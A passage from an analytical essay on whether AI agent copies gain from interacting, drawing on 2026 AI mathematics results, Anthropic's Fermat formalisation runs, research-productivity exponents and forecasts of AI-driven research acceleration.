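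People also took part in the exchange. "Our role was like a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups," the OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts told Metz in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. If experienced mathematicians helped decide which ideas to pass on, they may have supplied some of the judgement that the agents lacked.

The main method came from earlier human work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already built singularities by combining an infinite series of well-behaved solutions. In their constructions, the outside force stopped being smooth once they combined the solutions, and the prize problem requires a smooth force. The agents had to overcome this last obstacle, which was still very hard, but they didn't have to invent the whole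 approach by talking to one another.

Credit is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used AI models, including OpenAI's, to find a singularity in the Euler equations with an outside force. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI learned of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI denied this. Its mathematician Sébastien Bubeck said the agents had solved their Euler problem by totally different means, although their Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI maintains that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, but says it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. The more of the method that came from outside, by any route,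 the less of the result can be attributed to the exchange among agents.

The number of copies alone might explain much of the agents' success. As with the ten thousand physicists, even a tiny chance of success for each isolated agent could have been enough, and nobody knows what that chance was. The agents wrote about 48,000 tokens for each message they sent, so they did a lot of work between messages, but one short message can save a colleague days of work.

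I find it plausible that exchange helped, because a group that learns which approaches have failed needn't repeat them.

But a single successful run can't establish it. A proper test would use one version of the model throughout, give every agent the same starting material and the same number of tokens, and compare three arrangements: isolated agents, groups that talk only internally, and groups that also receive one another's ideas through an automatic procedure. Even a clear result would need repetition. If OpenAI ran two of these arrangements three times each and exactly three of the six runs succeeded, luck alone would put all three successes in one particular arrangement, chosen in advance, one time in 20. Each run would cost several million dollars, so it would be more practical to start with the Euler problem, which took only about 100 agents. The test would need a model that had never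 seen the published solution.

### Hundreds of results from single agents

A month later, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) relays OpenAI's statement that almost every result came from a single agent given a single prompt. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation per result at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium chatbot service.

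Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, assessed the release for the research group Paradigm 3. They estimate, very roughly, that the three hours correspond to 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000, which they say rules out swarms of 10,000 agents for a typical result. By their figures, the Navier–Stokes effort used as many tokens as 6,500 to 130,000 average results.

The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it produced a result on roughly 9 per cent of them. Leech and colleagues call this "insanely impressive" but point out that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45 per cent. OpenAI describes 63 per cent of the 372 problems as fully solved and reports special cases for another 27 per cent. By 10 October, 42 per cent of the results had a complete Lean proof, and OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen. The average cost covers only the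 successes. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, each result cost about eleven times as much, or between 1,100 and 11,000 dollars.

Copying explains how OpenAI got so many results so quickly, since thousands of agents can work on thousands of problems at once. But each agent's success on its own problem depended on the model's ability, not on the number of copies. Since the release shows that single agents can settle hundreds of open problems, the fact that a group settled Navier–Stokes is poor evidence that a group was necessary.

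Two of the most important results complicate this picture. The model proved that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, and the result is a big step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had then proved. OpenAI said this result didn't come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computation. The model also proved that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. That proof relies on two other new results from the same release, so some of these results did accumulate, whether one agent proved all three or several did.

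The 3,600 or so problems on which the model made no progress would make a good test of interaction. Researchers could draw a few hundred of them at random and give each to 100 isolated agents, to 100 agents that exchange ideas, and to one agent with a hundred times the usual budget. Nobody has published solutions that the agents could remember, and Lean could check every proof, so the isolated agents could achieve their pass@100 score in practice. If the connected agents solved clearly more problems than the isolated ones, exchange would be responsible. If the single agent did as well as the connected group, sceptics could reasonably argue that the group had only supplied more thinking time.

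### Fermat's Last Theorem, twice

The task in Anthropic's largest runs was to formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean, including every step that a human reader would take for granted. Wiles's proof ran to 129 pages and relied on centuries of earlier mathematics, most of which nobody had yet formalised.

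Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents completed the formalization in 11 days in August 2026, writing 13 million lines of Lean and proving about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Several earlier attempts failed because the agents made some progress but then lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) adds that the agents in those attempts lost track of which results depended on which, and duplicated work.

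The successful attempt used Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng and colleagues designed at Columbia University. It keeps a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements its proof depends on. An agent can use the graph to find a statement that is ready to prove, and can search descriptions of finished theorems to avoid proving one again. The platform also stores statements and proofs in separate files, which sped up the computer's checks.

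This before-and-after comparison is the best evidence in these runs that organisation matters. It doesn't isolate the effect of communication, because the platform also sped up checking and gave the agents a better record of their own work. Anthropic says the graph was particularly helpful against "memory degradation", which would also affect a lone agent. Anchan and Sen's ledger experiment likewise showed, on a small scale, that a good record can matter more than a second mind.

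The agents also changed one another's work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a day-by-day account, says that other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent told another that a claim about the coefficients of certain functions was wrong. The second agent checked, agreed and dropped its planned proof. On the fourth day, an agent saw that the proof of a lemma, which a colleague expected to take days, needed a major theorem that the project had estimated would take months. These interactions probably prevented a good deal of wasted effort, but a single agent that reread its work with a fresh context might have caught the same mistakes.

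In November Anthropic repeated the task with 1,000 agents, one leader and 999 helpers. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that the agents worked without Prove2Me or direction from a researcher. They claimed tasks and left notes in an ordinary shared database. Their proof was one seventh as long as the original.

| | August run | November run |
|---|---|---|
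| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Tokens written | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Tokens per hour, whole team | 23 million | 70 million |
| Model | Similar to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Supplied at the start | The theorem's statement and existing Lean libraries | 60 statements, a one-sentence sketch of the route, definitions and 47 proved lemmas |

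The second team finished about nine times faster because it wrote a third as many tokens and wrote them about three times as fast. Having more agents can explain the faster writing. The team probably needed fewer tokens largely because it had a better model and material from the first run, whose 60 statements laid out milestones that the first team had to find for itself.

The extra agents also added less than their number suggests. Even if the first team had 90 members, the second had eleven times as many and wrote only three times as fast, so each of its agents wrote little more than a quarter as much per hour as an agent on the first team. Some may have been waiting for tasks, for Lean to check a file or for another agent to prove a lemma they needed. Under Amdahl's law, extra workers bring diminishing returns when part of a job has to be done in order. Hardware also limits large teams.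 When Anthropic ran teams on one shared machine, more than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

Division of labour explains most of the Fermat results. The strict test of interaction can't show whether ideas also mattered, because the teams would pass it so easily. If the second team had split its budget among 1,000 isolated agents, each would have had about two million tokens, or roughly one token per line of the finished proof. None could have written the whole proof, so pass@1,000 would almost certainly be zero. The Towers of Hanoi system passed the strict test in much the same way.

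A better experiment would give every team the same model and the same lemmas and vary what its members may share. Two teams could both claim tasks and use finished lemmas, but only one could also exchange comments and criticism. The difference in their results would measure what exchanging ideas adds to dividing the work. Comparing each team with a single agent given the same task graph and total budget would show what the team gained besides speed. The single agent would need about 230 days on Fermat's Last Theorem at 100 tokens a second, so a smaller theorem would be more practical. One candidate is Vinogradov's three primes theorem, which Anthropic says agents on three personal subscriptions formalised through Prove2Me in three days.

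## What the answer changes in AI forecasts

Anthropic's second Fermat team was much larger than its first, but each of its agents got less done in an hour. Forecasters need a general rule for such cases, because they have to turn a predicted number of AI researchers into a predicted rate of progress. Many of them use a formula that the economist Charles Jones introduced in the 1990s. If A is the level of a technology and R is the number of people working to improve it, then A grows at the proportional rate

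c × R^λ / A^β

The constant c sets the scale, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the technology advances. The exponent λ measures the gain from adding researchers at any one time. Economists usually set it below one because researchers duplicate one another's work, a problem they call "stepping on toes".

With λ at 0.5, ten times as many researchers provide √10, or about 3.2, times the research input. But a team that works ten times faster finishes a year's work in about five weeks, so it provides ten times the input, as long as it never has to wait for anything outside the team. It would take a hundred times as many researchers to match that.

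AI researchers do have to wait, mostly for experiments that run on scarce computer chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Compute here means the computing power available for experiments. If it stays fixed, tenfold speed makes progress 3.5 times as fast, while ten times as many copies make it only 1.9 times as fast if λ is again 0.5.

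Much of the dispute about interaction is about the size of λ. A thousand isolated copies can do at most a thousand times the work of one, so their λ can't exceed one. Communication can raise λ by letting researchers know what others have already tried. If it also led to ideas that no researcher would have had alone, λ could exceed one, and doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of progress.

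Estimates of λ from human research already include some of this, because scientists read one another's papers and have different training. A forecaster who applies a human estimate to AI therefore assumes, perhaps without noticing, that AI systems will benefit about as much from their differences and communication as scientists do.

### Why the exponent is hard to estimate

Suppose two fields are equally ripe for discovery, but one has four times as many researchers and advances twice as fast. Then λ is log 2 / log 4, or 0.5. Real fields are rarely equally ripe, and researchers move to the ones where discoveries are easy, which makes extra people look more useful than they are. Following one field over time causes the opposite error, because ideas get harder to find while the field grows.

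Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues measured the combined effect in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined research productivity as the rate of progress divided by the effective number of researchers, which they calculated from research spending and wages. It fell in almost every area they examined, including crop yields and medicine. For the United States economy as a whole, it halved about every 13 years. Keeping up the usual pace of improvement in computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

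The chip figure isn't enough to determine λ. If λ is one, improving chips became 18 times harder. If λ is 0.5, it became only √18, or about 4.2, times harder, and duplication accounts for the rest.

Readers of *Superintelligence 5* had the same difficulty with science as a whole. One estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blamed poor organisation, since scientists can't absorb most of what others publish, which amounts to a very low λ. Another, who had worked on graphene, thought the easy discoveries had already been made, which amounts to a high β. The first experiments needed only a sheet of graphene and a few wires, but a publishable paper later required a flawless stack of several materials. A third reader observed that both explanations fit the facts.

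For some forecasts, the ratio r = λ/β is enough. Suppose AI systems do all AI research on a fixed stock of chips, and doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of copies they can run. R then rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress speeds up if r is above one and slows down if r is below one.

When technology and research effort have both grown steadily, r is the technology's growth rate divided by the research effort's growth rate. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* finds that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, so r is probably above one. A software intelligence explosion is accelerating progress driven by better software, without additional chips.

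But the history concerns human researchers. Suppose it gives an r of 1.2, and human λ is 0.5, so β is about 0.42. If AI copies duplicate one another's work more than humans do and their λ is 0.4, r falls to 0.96 and progress gradually slows. If they coordinate better than humans and their λ is 0.6, r rises to 1.44. If the software gains make the same researchers faster instead of more numerous, the exponent for labour is one and r is 2.4, as long as experiments don't hold them up. The answer to the dispute can therefore determine whether a forecast includes an explosion.

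### Reasons to expect a different exponent for copies

A growing field of human scientists usually has to hire less able people, which lowers estimates of λ based on human research, but a company can copy its best AI researcher. Copies can also read every result as soon as it appears, and they don't hide work from one another to publish first.

On the other hand, copies of one model share their training and are likely to try the same ideas. Models from different companies give similar answers too, as the metaphors about time showed. The formula for correlated votes suggests how severe this could be. With a correlation of 0.1, a million voters carry only as much information as ten independent ones, whereas with a λ of 0.5, a million researchers count as a thousand. Research isn't a vote, but it matters a great deal whether extra copies help less and less or stop helping.

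The economist Phil Trammell thinks forecasters have neglected this question. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) compares research with ordinary production. Twice as many factories can make twice as many goods, but two research teams that write the same paper have achieved little more than one. He calls the ability to divide, coordinate and recombine work a "missing parameter" in models of technological development. In a conversation published by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, he added that Jones's formula puts no hard limit on how much research can happen in parallel. With enough researchers, it predicts progress at any speed. Amdahl's law, by contrast, sets a ceiling whenever some of the work has to happen in order.

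### What the main forecasts assume

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. In it, a fictional company runs 200,000 copies of a coding system, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders, each working at thirty times human speed. The company's algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast, because extra coding labour has diminishing returns and there are other bottlenecks.

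AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* includes diversity in its definition of a "superhuman coder". The system must do coding tasks in AI research thirty times as fast as the company's best coder, and must have "enough diversity of expertise" to be that much faster than top coders with other skills too. This definition requires one system to know many things, but it doesn't count any gain from exchange between systems that know different things.

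The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, has since built a mathematical model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes two predecessors, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, which split AI research into many tasks and estimate how many of them AI can do. The project's model adds up human and AI coding labour and raises the total to a power of about 0.5. It combines the result with computing power for experiments, and multiplies by "research taste", the ability to choose experiments worth running. In the model, even unlimited coding labour would speed up research by only a limited factor, though the project's 90 per cent range for that factor is 2 to 201.

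The model averages the research taste of a company's researchers. A thousand copies of one researcher therefore count the same as a thousand different researchers with equal average taste, even if the different researchers would correct one another's mistakes. The modellers acknowledge that they don't represent how human and AI taste might complement each other, and that the penalty for working in parallel should ideally differ between humans and AI systems.

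Their 2026 updates changed the evidence more than they changed this structure. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) based its forecasts partly on coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's central estimate in August was that uplift was 2 and that the amount above 1 was doubling every five months. On that trend, uplift reaches 20 in May 2028. He expects that a company at that point would rather lose its human programmers than its AI help with coding.

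Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, uses a simpler approach in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. Its forecast depends on the initial speed-up when AI takes over AI research, on r, which determines whether progress accelerates, and on how far software can improve before it reaches physical limits. The paper gives about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years would. Because r combines the effects of ideas getting harder to find and of duplicated work, any benefit from diversity or exchange would not appear separately.

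So none of these forecasts has a separate term for interaction or diversity. Leaving one out is reasonable when a model already has many uncertain parameters, and a modeller who expects interaction to help could choose a higher λ. But with a fixed λ, a thousand isolated copies count as just as productive as a thousand well-organised ones, and the groups that He and colleagues studied show how different the results can be.

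### Research acceleration at Anthropic

The most direct evidence about AI research comes from METR, which evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimates Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace.

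Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

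This is good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but it doesn't show how. Programmers may finish sooner because an assistant writes their code. Agents may run more experiments at once, or catch mistakes in one another's work. People and AI systems may also correct each other. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* noted in August that people still choose the research goals and check the results. All these effects would raise the same index, and METR published no separate figures for the stages of model training. The unpublished data might show more, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

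The distinction matters for interpreting an earlier survey, from April, in which Anthropic's employees estimated on average that AI made them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says this could mean everyone doing everything four times faster, including thinking and meetings, but considers that very unlikely. With compute fixed, Greenblatt's formula implies that working four times faster would make progress 2.1 times as fast. If the employees instead meant that AI was like having four times as many staff, progress would be only about 1.5 times as fast at a λ of 0.5.

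Tadepalli thinks METR attributes too much of the acceleration to AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has a reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. If labour and compute both double, progress doubles, but compute accounts for 45 per cent of the proportional gain. After correcting for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli's argument is about compute for research.

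The assessment has already changed forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take it to mean that AI makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of an effect this large by November. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They reached no strong conclusions about why their model was wrong. Part of the reason could be that AI systems work in parallel better than the model assumes, but better research taste or more compute could also have contributed.

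Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, extrapolates further and finds that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. That depends on r staying high as the number of AI researchers grows. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A company working at twice its old pace may also be far from the point where copies duplicating each other's work becomes the main problem.

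### Copies that share a goal

The computer scientist Wei Dai has a more general reason to expect copies to work together well. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019) starts from the observation that large companies have many advantages but stop growing at some point, because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. Much of that cost comes from conflicting interests, since managers have to monitor employees and people who want different things can't trust one another's reports.

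Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would be able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. Dai argues that if every worker in a company were an AGI loyal to the chief executive, these costs would almost disappear and the company could grow much larger. He sees no efficiency reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run the whole economy. Countries that did this might outcompete the rest.

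The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that communication still takes effort when people share goals. When he worked in large companies, he struggled because the overall plan was too big and complex to understand, not because he disagreed with it. Dai answered that a company could let its divisions operate almost as separate firms and coordinate them only when that helped. Shah came to agree that conflicts of interest are the larger problem, but Dai remained somewhat unsure, because Robin Hanson had told him that people with identical values could still coordinate badly. Dai also recalled that many intellectuals once expected central planning to outperform markets, and called this a warning about predicting the future from theory.

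Experiments by He and colleagues support Shah's point about communication. Their agents were copies of one model with a common goal, yet the groups that organised themselves used most of their tokens on coordination. Shared goals do make it easier to impose a better organisation, because no agent has a reason to resist it.

Dai's argument allows the copies to think differently. He compares them with emulations of human brains. A company that gave each job to the emulated person who did it best would end up with workers who had different values, whereas he expects copies of an AGI to specialise while keeping the same goal. If he is right, a company of AGI copies could have some cognitive diversity without the conflicts that usually come with it.

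### Three pictures of the future

Forecasters who disagree about copies and interaction tend to imagine different AI economies. Some imagine a single system so capable that the number of other systems hardly matters, while others imagine millions of copies of a few models doing most of the work. *What fully automated firms will look like* describes a hypothetical Google that replaces its 30,000 middle managers with AI copies of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that if a few companies each ran a million copies of their smartest AIs, about ten minds would decide almost everything.

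The remaining possibility is a society of varied systems, like the one Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas expect. *AGIs as collectives* describes something between the last two possibilities. It argues that developers will copy a single AGI many times and connect the copies to share new knowledge, so that the group can do more than any member.

| | One dominant system | Uniform workforce | Varied society |
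|---|---|---|---|
| Best use of extra computing power | A faster or more capable system | More copies of the best model | Different systems, and better ways for them to exchange work |
| Effect of doubling the number of agents | Small | Progress rises by a factor of about 2^λ | Depends on whether the new agents know or try different things |
| Effect of adding a weaker but different model | None | Almost none | Sometimes large on hard problems |
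| Main limit on progress | Steps that must happen in order, and waiting for experiments | Duplicated work and shared mistakes | Cost of communication and conflicting goals |

The forecasts from Forethought and the AI Futures Project are closest to the uniform workforce, although the models in them also become more capable. In a uniform workforce, a small lead could grow quickly, because the company with the best model can copy it as soon as it has the chips. But if progress depends on variety, a company that uses only its own model would repeatedly run into the same blind spots, so it would have a reason to buy work from its rivals even while its own model was the best.
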